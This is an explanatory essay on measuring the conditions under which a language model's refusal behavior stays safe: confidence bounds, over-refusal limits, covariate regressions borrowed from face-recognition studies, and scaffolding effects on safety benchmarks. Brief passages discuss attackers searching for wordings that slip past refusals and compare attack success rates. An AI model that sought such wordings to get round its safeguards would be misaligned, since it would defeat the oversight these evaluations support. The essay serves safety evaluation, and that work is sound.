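# Mapping the Operating Envelope of a Model's Safety Behavior

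## Safety that holds only under stated conditions

Developers train most public language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses. The rate means little unless we know which requests were tested, because a model should refuse only the harmful ones. A model can therefore make two kinds of error. Harmful compliance is giving real help with a harmful request, or taking the harmful action itself if the model has the means. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each reply.

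Many tests of refusal use short exchanges in English, but the same model may also work in Hindi, at the end of a 50,000-token document (a token is a word or part of one), or with tools, which are functions that let it search files, send email or run code. A covariate is any measurable feature of a deployment that may change how often an outcome occurs, and a condition is one combination of covariate values, such as Hindi with 50,000 tokens of context and tools available. The operating envelope of a model's safety behavior is the set of conditions in which tests have shown, at a stated confidence, that the rate of unsafe behavior stays below a stated tolerance. Aviation, software reliability and automated driving have older versions of this idea, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

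### What an average leaves out

Take an invented model that complies with 1% of harmful requests in English chat and with 21% in Hindi with tools. If 95% of the harmful requests arrive through English chat and 5% through the Hindi product, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%.

Reverse the mix and it becomes

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 21% = 20%.

Both sums use the same model and differ only in the traffic. The 2% failure rate therefore depends on the developer's customers as well as the model, and a buyer in Delhi who plans to attach tools learns almost nothing from it. A model that failed 2% of the time under every condition would have the same published rate but need quite different repairs.

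One of the larger experiments on how models' safety varies with conditions comes from radiology. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions under six conditions, collecting 40,800 answers. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In others, they also received passages that software had retrieved from a reference site, or a short explanation by a clinician. The rate of high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to clinical harm if someone acted on them, averaged 12.0% with the question alone and 2.6% with the clinician's explanation. Across all models and conditions, the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk error and the model family for 8%.

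Those shares depend on which conditions enter the grid. Two of the six conditions included text by a clinician who already knew the right answer, which no hospital can supply in advance. The retrieval systems that a hospital could install moved the error rate much less, to 9.6% and 10.3%. These are also errors of medical judgment, not harmful compliance. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring harmful compliance, since it scores the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in business settings. One model has a perfect safety score in five conditions and 0.792 in the sixth. Its unweighted average is 0.965, which suggests a slight weakness across all six. Another model scores 1.000 in one condition and 0.167 in another.

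### The envelope as a set

Write x for a condition and p(x) for the probability that the model complies with a harmful request drawn from a stated pool in that condition. Nobody can observe p(x). Testers send n requests, the judge finds k failures, and k/n is the estimate. From the same counts a statistician computes an upper confidence bound U(x), using a procedure whose result lies at or above the true p(x) in, say, 95% of repeated tests. If τ is the tolerance, the envelope is

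E = { x : U(x) < τ }.

The upper bound on the failure rate, not just the estimate, has to be below the tolerance, because a model can pass every run of a small test by luck. Every score in the *DEPUTYBENCH* column with the 0.792 is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests about 24 runs per model. A model with no failures in 24 independent runs has an estimated failure rate of zero and a 95% upper bound of about 12%. It would need about 150 runs without a failure to bring that bound below a tolerance of 2%.

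A condition that nobody has tested has no bound and so lies outside the envelope, however well the model might in fact behave there. Inside the envelope, the traffic mix stops mattering: a weighted average of rates that all lie below τ lies below τ too, whatever the weights. This is the repair for the sums above. Given large enough tests and a tolerance of 2%, the invented model's envelope contains English chat and excludes Hindi with tools, and it goes on doing so when the customers change. (The argument needs all the bounds to hold at once. Twenty independent 95% bounds usually will not, so a careful claim makes each of them stricter.)

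The definition allows E to be empty. *FORTIS* (2026) tested whether agents keep to the authority a task requires, and found that they did so only when the request made the required level nearly explicit. In one of its tasks, the model received a document stating in plain language what a given skill could and could not do, yet failure rates across model families still ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. For those models, the envelope for that task is empty at any ordinary tolerance.

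Each p(x) is still an average over the requests within one condition, so it can hide clusters of dangerous errors, a difficulty that the set notation obscures. Wind and colleagues found such clustering. On the 15 worst questions, the rate of high-risk error without any reference text ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%, compared with 12.0% overall. If a cluster has a feature that can be identified in advance, such as its subject matter, that feature should become a covariate. Otherwise, no boundary based on covariates will exclude the cluster.

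### A separate limit on over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero in every condition. Its envelope covers the world, and it is useless. A deployment therefore needs a second inequality, with its own tolerance:

U_H(x) < τ_H and U_O(x) < τ_O,

where H stands for harmful compliance and O for over-refusal.

Merging the two errors into one score can hide important differences between models. Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful. Model A complies with 10% of the harmful requests and refuses none of the harmless ones, while model B complies with none of the harmful requests and refuses 10% of the harmless ones. Both score 95%. At the same error rates, if each model received 100,000 real requests, of which 100 were harmful, A would help with 10 harmful requests and B would refuse 9,990 harmless ones. Which outcome is worse depends on what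 the 10 harmful requests were for, but the models score the same because half the test requests are harmful and both errors have equal weight. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a related criticism of benchmarks that record only whether a model refused or answered, because such a record doesn't show whether the model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction.

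The two numbers can also move separately in practice. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, the safety score of GPT 6 Astra, an OpenAI model, barely changes across the benchmark's three levels (1.000, 0.989 and 0.990), while its task completion rate rises from 0.879 to 0.917 and then falls to 0.720. Completion can fall for reasons other than over-refusal, but someone who read only the safety scores would miss the drop.

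### Reliability, part by part

Reliability engineers worked out how to state conditional claims long before language models existed. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a standard reference work for systems engineers, defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions, without failure, for a given period of time. A reliability claim must therefore specify the function, the conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale.

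A language model's safety function is to help with harmless requests and withhold help from harmful ones. This requires a written policy on which requests are harmful. Two companies with different policies can both count correctly and still get different rates of success from the same transcripts.

The stated conditions are the covariates. In the glossary entry, covariates include environment, load and anything else that affects a component's life. For a model, language and user population resemble environment, and context length is roughly analogous to load.

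A claim of "0.5% failures" is incomplete without the rule used to label failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies to 90 prompts from each model and counted failures under several definitions. The broader definitions included gibberish or replies that merely did not refuse. The size of the gap between models depended on the definition.

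The SEBoK entry allows time to be measured in cycles, miles or landings instead of hours. A model does not wear out as hours pass, so the natural unit is the request, the conversation or the finished task. If each harmful request has a failure probability p, the expected number of failures in Q such requests is Q × p, which is also the formula in the stress-testing paper. At p = 0.1%, a million harmful requests yield about 1,000 failures. The chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 37% for the same p and n = 1,000. Independence is a generous assumption, since a person who wants a forbidden answer will reword the question and try again.

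Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A safety claim about such an application has to name the model version that the testers used, and it no longer applies once that version is replaced.

### Air temperature and altitude

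Airplane certification gives stated operating conditions legal force. Section 25.1527 of Title 14 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), part of the American rules for transport category airplanes (broadly, airliners), requires certification to establish the extremes of air temperature and altitude at which the airplane may operate. The rule contains no figures, and the limits depend on each airplane's structure, engines, equipment and behavior in flight. eCFR's *Operating Limitations and Information* (2026), part of the government's online edition of the regulations, still listed the section in July 2026, along with limits on airspeed, weight and the minimum crew.

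According to SKYbrary's *Hot Weather Operations*, an aviation safety article, virtually all commercial aircraft have a published environmental envelope that gives the maximum air temperature for each pressure altitude. The temperature limit depends on altitude, which is an example of what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one covariate depends on the value of another. The conditions that affect a model's safety behavior can interact in the same way. A model might stay within tolerance in Hindi without tools and in English with tools, but exceed it in Hindi with tools. Separate lists of approved languages and approved tools would not show this.

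The neighboring section 25.1525 bases the permitted kinds of operation on both the airplane's category and its installed equipment. A language model's closest equivalent to installed equipment is its scaffold, the software around it that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. Test results for a bare model do not automatically apply to the same model inside a scaffold, just as clearance for one set of instruments does not cover another.

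### Profiles of use and domains of design

For software, operating conditions can be described by the inputs a program receives rather than by temperature and altitude. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) noted that a program has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and that it may work on one input and fail on another that differs by a single bit. They proposed treating the inputs a program receives in service as random draws from an operational profile, which specifies the inputs and how often each occurs. Testers choose cases in proportion to the profile, record the running time between failures, and continue until the failure rate meets its target at the chosen confidence. In their worked example, 98 failures over 11.03 hours of processor time gave a best estimate of 0.85 failures an hour, with a 95% upper limit of 1.47. Both were above the target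 of 0.05, so testing had to continue.

A result of this kind applies only to the usage profile under which it was measured. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta testing, the trial by early users, differed from what the engineers had expected. They attributed the gap to a difference between the test profile and the profile in use, the same effect as in the 2% and 20% example.

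For a language model, the operational profile is how often each condition occurs in actual use. An operator can use it to work out how much of the traffic the envelope covers. For the invented model, the envelope covers 95% of harmful requests in one market but only 5% in the other, where the safety claim is still correct but of little use. The profile cannot replace the envelope, because a rare condition with a very high failure rate barely affects a profile-weighted average.

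The other half of the vocabulary comes from automated driving, where an operational design domain is the written description of the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the international standard ISO 34501, whose conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. This description makes the test space smaller, because testers need to cover only the roads and weather it includes.

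Skoglund and colleagues also distinguish restrictive domains, which include only the conditions listed, from permissive ones, which include every condition not explicitly excluded. The choice matters for language models because a permissive domain would include every language and tool that nobody had thought to rule out, and those are the conditions without test results.

A design domain is the set of conditions a model is intended to handle, and the designer writes it before testing. The envelope is the set of conditions that tests show the model can handle. Where the domain extends beyond the envelope, somebody has to shrink the domain or improve the model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, treats the domain as a certified subset of all possible states of the world, and holds that when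 an agent leaves the domain, every guarantee that depends on it is void. The subset reflects permission as well as ability. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

### Khlaaf's proposal

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes building an operational design domain into the risk assessment of AI systems in general, including general-purpose models. The paper came from the security firm Trail of Bits and appeared again as a preprint in June 2026. Khlaaf observes that most audits measure a system's general properties without defining an operating envelope. Without one, a general-purpose model has so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that evaluation becomes "intractable".

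Khlaaf concludes that evaluators do not need to first assess a model for every conceivable task, and should carry out one risk assessment for each intended use. Other industries do not assess systems for every use either. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather is not cleared for city streets or storms. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

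Khlaaf offers five categories for describing a use: the application domain, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the component or interface through which a hazard arises), protected characteristics such as age or religion, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the categories for every hazard they can identify. The categories are a loose fit as covariates for refusal behavior, because language appears only as a protected characteristic, a possible ground of discrimination, and conversation length does not appear at all. Khlaaf does invite users to add their own categories.

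The more serious gap is that an assessor who follows Khlaaf's scheme ends up with a well-described domain but no measured failure rate for it. The scheme defines a hazard's risk as its probability multiplied by its severity, but Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods out of scope and calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem. Estimates of p(x), with their bounds, would supply the missing rate for hazards that a test can reproduce.

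### Whether a general-purpose model can have an envelope

A skeptic could accept this for airplanes but deny that it applies to AI models. Lee and colleagues observe that safety arguments in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. The same model can draft wedding speeches and edit payroll code. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) adds that even for safety-critical systems with a definite job, experts find it increasingly hard to specify the operational design domain as the system and its surroundings grow more complex.

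A model's text inputs also don't fall along a scale as altitudes do. An engineer who knows how a wing behaves at 8,000 and 12,000 meters has good physical grounds for predicting how it will behave at 10,000, but there is no halfway point between English and Hindi, and changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which develops a statistical method for certifying AI failure rates, acknowledges that the method suits continuous inputs, such as those from the optical sensors in an automatic braking system, but that small changes to a text do not behave like random noise in an image.

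The reply to the first objection is that even a general model may be deployed under specific conditions. A hospital that installs an assistant decides who may log in, which languages the assistant supports, how long a conversation may run and which tools it can reach. Each decision fixes a covariate or limits its range. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and found that claims about AI are most commonly conditional. One of their examples is a claim that a system is safe when authorized employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. This approach works less well for a public chatbot, because its operator fixes very few conditions, and the envelope that can honestly be claimed may be small.

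The skeptic is right about the missing axes, but the conclusion is too strong. Some covariates do have an order, such as the number of tokens or conversation turns. For the others, a restrictive domain requires only a list of tested values, and mixed-effects models, a kind of regression already used in face recognition research, can estimate effects for unordered categories. Wording still varies within a condition. Musa and Ackerman had the same problem with their single bits and handled it by sampling. Random sampling does not require smoothness in the inputs, only a stated population to draw from. But attackers do not choose their inputs at random, so a bound based on ordinary harmful requests is no evidence about a determined attack. A claim meant to cover attacks has to include them among its test conditions.

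The reply also assumes that a deployment stays within its documented limits. *Bounding the Black Box* treats its certified rate as void once real use shifts materially from the tested parameters, yet Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they examined connected safety claims to monitoring in operation. Instructing the model to stay in its domain is not enough either. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested models assigned a specific purpose and found that all of them were unreliable at refusing requests outside it, although short additions to the prompt helped substantially. It is safer to put the check in separate software that runs before the model answers. Such software can identify Hindi or count tokens with little compute, but deciding whether a question is medical or legal is harder, and the software will sometimes get it wrong.

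## How face recognition researchers modeled performance by condition

Testing every condition separately soon requires many runs. Ten languages, five context lengths and four sets of tools make 200 conditions. Supporting a tolerance of 2% takes at least about 150 harmful requests per condition, or 30,000 runs in total, and a single failure in any condition would mean more. A regression can use fewer runs because it estimates the effect of Hindi, for example, from every condition that includes Hindi. It also shows which covariates change the failure rate, and which do so only in combination.

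In the 2000s, a group at Colorado State University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built regressions of this kind for face recognition. Their covariates were features such as age, glasses, face size and setting, but the statistical problem was nearly the same.

### A yes or no for each person

A face verification system compares two photographs, computes a similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The verification rate is the share of genuine pairs that it accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a verification rate means little without the false accept rate at the same threshold.

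Givens, Beveridge and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to 1,072 pairs of portraits, one pair per person (*Repeated Measures GLMM Estimation of Subject-Related and False Positive Threshold Effects*, 2005). Beveridge explains the procedure in workshop slides (*Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance*, 2006). The researchers compared each person's first portrait with everybody's second, which gave 1,072 genuine scores and 1,148,112 impostor scores. They set a threshold that let through 1 in 10,000 impostor scores, then recorded a 1 for each person whose genuine pair passed and a 0 for everyone else. They repeated this at six looser thresholds, the loosest of which let through 1 in 100.

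With one outcome per person, a regression can estimate the effect of age while holding the other recorded attributes fixed. Comparing group averages would have been simpler, but it would have mixed the effects of different attributes. If bangs are more common among the young people in the collection, the difference between the young and old averages includes any effect of bangs.

### Log-odds

An ordinary regression adds up effects on the probability itself, and the sum can exceed 1. The group therefore used log-odds, which can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2, and 0.99 has 4.6.

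One of Beveridge's examples shows that the same change in log-odds can change a probability by different amounts, depending on where it starts. The example concerns a related outcome, whether the right person came first in a search of the whole collection. For one algorithm, the estimated probability was 0.916 for a young man with standard attributes and 0.951 for an older man who was otherwise the same. That is a rise of 3.5 percentage points, or 0.58 in log-odds (from 2.39 to 2.97). The same 0.58 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.64, an increase of 14 percentage points.

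Safety tests usually start with harmful compliance rates near zero, where a given shift in log-odds changes the rate less than it would at moderate rates. A shift of 1.5 raises a rate of 1% to 4%, which looks tolerable, but raises a rate of 20% to 53%.

### The equation, term by term

Take a person i in age group a, with or without bangs (b), at false accept rate α. In slightly simplified notation, the model in Beveridge's slides is

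log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + A_a + B_b + γ log α + δ_a log α + π_i.

The log-odds that the system verifies a person are the sum of a general level, an amount for the person's age group, an amount for bangs, a slope (adjusted for age group) times the logarithm of the false accept rate, and an amount specific to that person.

A_a and B_b are fixed effects. The researchers want to compare these particular values, old with young or bangs with no bangs, and the fit estimates a number for each. The slope γ is also a fixed effect. It multiplies log α instead of α because the group's plots showed the log-odds of verification rising roughly linearly with log α.

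The adjustment δ_a is an interaction. If it were zero for every age group, loosening the threshold would add the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Givens and colleagues found that the effect of the false accept rate depended on age, gender and bangs. Interactions between yes/no covariates work the same way. Suppose a language model complies with 1% of harmful requests in English without tools, 2% in Hindi without tools, and 2% in English with tools. Each change adds 0.70 to the log-odds, so without an interaction the predicted rate for Hindi with tools is about 4%. If the measured rate is 21%, the interaction term is the remaining difference in log-odds, 1.86.

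The last term, π_i, is a random effect, which makes the model "mixed", meaning that it has both fixed and random effects. Beveridge says the researchers included π_i because some people are harder to recognize than others, but they aren't interested in who those people are. They assume that the 1,072 values of π_i, one per person, come from a normal distribution centered on zero, and they estimate its width.

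Leaving π_i out would make the results look more certain than they are. Seven thresholds and 1,072 people give 7,504 outcomes, but anyone who passes the strictest threshold also passes the other six. A regression that treated the outcomes as independent would count that person's seven passes as seven separate pieces of evidence about, for example, the effect of age. Differences among people can also be large. Givens, Beveridge and colleagues (2013), in *Introduction to face recognition and evaluation of algorithm performance*, found in another data set that these differences were the main source of variation in verification when the algorithm performed well.

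The random effect also changes how to read a predicted probability. Suppose the personal amounts have a standard deviation of 1, and a typical person has a 0.916 chance of success. The chance is 0.80 for somebody one standard deviation harder to recognize and 0.97 for somebody one standard deviation easier. The drop is larger than the gain, so the average over everybody is below 0.916. Similarly, when harmful compliance is rare, its average rate over a pool of requests is higher than the rate for a typical request, so a safety claim about the pool needs to use the average.

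### 110,514 pairs from 345 people

The Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 had 22 participants from 10 countries. At a false accept rate of 0.001, the software wrongly rejected about 1 person in 100 when both photographs were taken in a controlled setting, and between 10 and 40 in 100 when one was taken in a hallway or outdoors. In *Focus on Quality, Predicting FRVT 2006 Performance* (2008), Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues looked for covariates that would explain the failures.

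In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 Experiment 4 Covariate Study*, Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2008) combined the scores of three leading algorithms into one and compared hallway and outdoor photographs with mugshot-style portraits. This gave 110,514 genuine pairs from 345 people, or about 320 per person. The covariates included gender, race, age, glasses, the size of the face in pixels, and whether the new photograph was taken indoors or outdoors.

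They also used edge density as a measure of focus. A filter computes how abruptly the brightness changes at each point, and edge density is the sum of these values within an ellipse around the face. A sharp photograph should have more abrupt changes than a blurred one.

The estimated verification rate ranged from about 0.70 to above 0.95 indoors, depending on edge density and face size, and from about 0.1 to nearly 0.9 outdoors, at a false accept rate of 0.001. No covariate had a single effect across all conditions, because four of them interacted: the edge density of each of the two photographs, the size of the face in the new photograph, and the setting. Edge density mattered most indoors, while face size mattered most outdoors.

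Strangely, the algorithms did better on photographs with lower edge density. Beveridge and colleagues pointed out that by this analysis an out-of-focus picture was of higher quality, and asked whether the measure had captured quality, something else in the environment, or an aberration of the algorithms.

Combining three algorithms into one score also hid differences among them. *FRVT 2006* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) modeled the algorithms separately and found that edge density could move the estimated verification rate from about 0.15 to 0.85, but not consistently across algorithms or settings. *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study of three other algorithms, found almost no covariate that affected all of them in the same way and to the same degree. The covariates also shifted verification rates by more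 than the average gap between the two best algorithms. If language models behave similarly, the effect of Hindi on one model is weak evidence about its effect on another, and a buyer may learn more from the conditions of use than from a ranking of models.

### Measurable, predictive and actionable

The group's slides suggest that useful covariates are measurable, predictive and actionable. Software must be able to compute the covariate from the available material, the covariate must predict success or failure, and somebody must be able to do something about it. Gender can meet the first two criteria but not the third, because checkpoint staff cannot change it. They can, however, ask a traveler to take off glasses or step indoors. For a language model, context length is a good candidate, because software can count the tokens before the model answers and an operator can cap them. The user's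 intention may predict harm better than anything else, but no software can measure it directly.

With 110,514 pairs, nearly every covariate and interaction will be statistically significant. If the pairs were independent and split into two equal groups, a difference between verification rates of 90.0% and 90.5% would pass the usual significance test. Analysts therefore have to decide how large an effect must be before they call a covariate or interaction predictive, and the answer depends on the use. A difference of two percentage points may be too small to matter at a checkpoint, but it equals the entire tolerance for harmful compliance if that tolerance is 2%.

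Beveridge and colleagues marked the boundary of the observed data on their plots of the estimated rates. The equation returns a probability for any combination of face size and edge density, but for combinations that never occurred in the data, that probability comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A claim about a language model needs a similar boundary around the context lengths and languages that testers sampled.

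Even inside that boundary, the assumed shape can mislead. In *Modeling Score Distributions and Continuous Covariates*, McCurrie, Nicholson and colleagues (2020) criticize covariate studies for assuming straight-line trends and for cutting continuous covariates into bins. They re-examined a study that had grouped everyone aged 50 to 70 together. The data contained fewer photographs toward the upper end of that range, so people in their early fifties dominated the group's score. A model that let performance vary smoothly with age gave lower estimates for the oldest people, with much more uncertainty. A bin labeled "over 50,000 tokens" could mislead in the same way if most of its conversations are only slightly longer than 50,000 tokens.

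### Sharpness that turned out to be lighting

Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2010) made the correction by looking at the images. In *Quantifying How Lighting and Focus Affect Face Recognition Performance*, they noticed that images with high edge density often showed people outdoors in harsh light, and that recognition often failed when direct sun struck a face from the side. Light from the side casts shadows, which add edges to the image.

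*Covariates & Quality Measures*, a talk by the same team (Draper, Beveridge and colleagues), reports that the best predictor of recognition in the 2006 data was the date of the photograph. The photographers set up the camera once a day, so the date determined the location, the background and, roughly, the light. The date was measurable and highly predictive, but it would be useless for predicting recognition in photographs taken the following month.

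To separate the possible causes, the group needed a better measure of each. For lighting, they averaged the faces of 68 people photographed in a laboratory under each of 24 lighting arrangements. They then compared each new photograph with the 24 averages to get a single number, positive for light from the front and negative for light from the side. For focus, they measured only the strongest edges, in the direction where the image was most blurred. On 54 hand-picked photographs, ranking by this measure roughly matched the researchers' own ranking by sharpness, while ranking by edge density did not.

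They then compared nested models, in which the smaller model contains only some of the larger one's terms. The baseline had the other covariates but neither edge density nor setting. They added lighting, edge density, or both to it, and checked how well each version predicted which pairs would fail. Lighting alone predicted failures better than edge density alone. The model with both did no better than the one with lighting alone, and their curves in the plot coincide.

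Phillips and colleagues expected focus to predict failure better than edge density, but it did slightly worse. Adding focus to a model that already included lighting did not improve the predictions, even when they allowed the two to interact. Lighting had a large effect, with the estimated verification rate falling from about 0.95 under frontal light to roughly 0.65 under the strongest side light. Knowing whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors still helped a little, so the lighting measure did not capture everything about the setting.

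Edge density was a proxy covariate, meaning it predicted failure because it varied with something else that caused failure. A proxy can be good enough for forecasting as long as that link holds, but it is dangerous to act on. A passport office that believed the 2008 interpretation might have blurred its photographs, which would have lowered their edge density without removing any shadows. Similarly, suppose a language model complies with harmful requests more often in long conversations. Capping conversation length will help if length itself is the cause, but if long conversations just tend to be the ones with tools attached, a cap will turn away harmless users and leave the risky configuration running.

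Draper and colleagues therefore argue in their talk that a quality measure should be explainable as well as predictive, computable and controllable. They applied the same caution to race. Six studies had suggested that algorithms recognized East Asian faces more easily, but the test collections contained mostly white faces. An East Asian face therefore had fewer similar faces for an algorithm to confuse it with, and the team decided that they could not draw a conclusion from the studies.

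Comparing nested models does not establish cause by itself. The group estimated the lighting from existing photographs and tested the idea on the same 2006 data that had produced the edge density effect, so something else that accompanies side light could be responsible. McCurrie and colleagues distinguish such natural studies from synthetic ones, in which the researcher alters the image but not the person's identity. Language-model testers can usually do the equivalent by sending the same request with and without tools. This removes many proxies but not all, since a translated request, for example, may differ from the original in clarity as well as language.

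Any covariate is also limited in what it can explain. Phillips and Beveridge (2009), in *An Introduction to Biometric-completeness*, proved that finding a perfect quality measure for a face recognition algorithm is equivalent to finding a perfect verification algorithm. Intuitively, anyone who knew exactly which decisions were wrong could reverse them. Likewise, a covariate that identified every request on which a language model would fail would be a perfect safety filter. Real covariates leave some variation unexplained, and the random effect absorbs part of it.

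### When both kinds of error move

The early model treats the false accept rate as a setting, with one value for the whole collection. In *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2015) examined how this rate varies by condition. They used 1,401 handheld videos of 265 people in locations such as a sunny lawn and a dark hallway, and fixed one threshold so that the overall false accept rate was 0.10. Across pairs of locations, the actual rate for one algorithm ranged from 0.01 to 0.43. Part of that range came from comparing videos shot in the same week, which look alike for reasons unrelated to the faces. Without same-week comparisons, the range was still 0.01 to 0.22.

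For all three algorithms in the study, settings with a higher verification rate also tended to have a higher false accept rate. A setting that looked easy had often only raised all the similarity scores, for strangers as well as for genuine pairs. Similarly, a condition could make a model less likely to refuse any request, which would reduce over-refusal but increase harmful compliance. A test with only harmless requests would show this as an improvement. Over-refusal and harmful compliance therefore each need their own regression, or at least their own term.

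### Prompts in the place of people

In a safety test, each prompt corresponds to a person in the face recognition study. Some harmful requests are much more likely than others to get through, and the evaluator mostly wants to know about the pool they came from. Each prompt appears under several conditions, as each face appeared at several thresholds, so its outcomes are correlated and the statistical model needs a random effect for prompts. It may also need one for judges who label many replies. The 110,514 face pairs came from only 345 people, and a safety test can be limited in the same way. Ten thousand runs of the same 50 prompts would give the evaluator a lot of information about those prompts but little about a new one.

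Prompts are easier to compare across conditions than faces, because a tester can run the same prompt under every condition. Each person has only one age on the day of a test, so measuring the effect of age always requires comparing different people. However, a language model may refuse a request and then comply with it a minute later, while a typical face recognition algorithm gives the same pair of photographs the same score every time. Testers therefore have to repeat each prompt to detect this variation.

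The analogy with face recognition fails when somebody is trying to defeat the system. Nobody in these studies was doing that, and the impostors were pairs of different people, with no disguises. The random effect describes cases that arrive by chance, whereas an attacker can search for wordings that work. Suppose a typical harmful request has a 1% chance of success, and the spread among wordings has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. A wording three standard deviations above the mean succeeds about 48% of the time. Only 1 wording in 740 is that extreme, so an evaluator who samples 100 prompts will probably never see one. Somebody who tries a thousand probably will, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer.

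## Measuring the same outcome in every condition

A regression on test results needs a label of 0 or 1 for every run. The face recognition researchers could trust their labels because they knew who was in each photograph, but in a safety test the judge's label may be wrong. If the judge is wrong more often in Hindi than in English, the coefficient for Hindi will include that difference in error. Extra runs make the coefficient more precise but don't remove the error.

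Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. They discuss a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The testers had drawn 392 replies to each request for the first method and kept the most promising one, but had drawn only one reply per request for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so much of the gap could come from the difference in the number of attempts. To compare conditions, a tester has to use the same number of attempts per request in each.

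### The same questions with and without options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, set out to learn whether safety scores survive when a model works inside a scaffold, and found that a good part of the answer depended on the form of the questions. The study compared six models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in four configurations:

- In the direct configuration, the model receives a question and answers it.
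- In ReAct, the model alternates reasoning with calls to simple tools, such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls called workers answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third measures sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, within which a scaffold's effect would count as practically zero.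 After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. After seeing the main results, Gringras designed a follow-up experiment in which five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The last two rows of the table are controls that do not measure safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
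|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety items, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points and also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus led in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). This may be because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer next to the independent one, while an open-ended question requires the model to write its own.

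A program recorded the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a judge model graded the open answers, so the gaps between the two formats reflect changes in both the replies and the scoring. Gringras therefore treats them as differences between measurement procedures, and they are not evidence that the models became safer when the options were removed.

### What map-reduce left out

Across the four benchmarks, the pooled safety rate was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both scaffolds' differences from direct questions fell within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one additional failure for every 14 questions. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%.

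To find out why, Gringras recorded what passed between the calls in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. The scaffold had therefore changed the format of the test partway through, so the workers were answering open questions and the final call, which did see the options, had to turn their answers into a letter.

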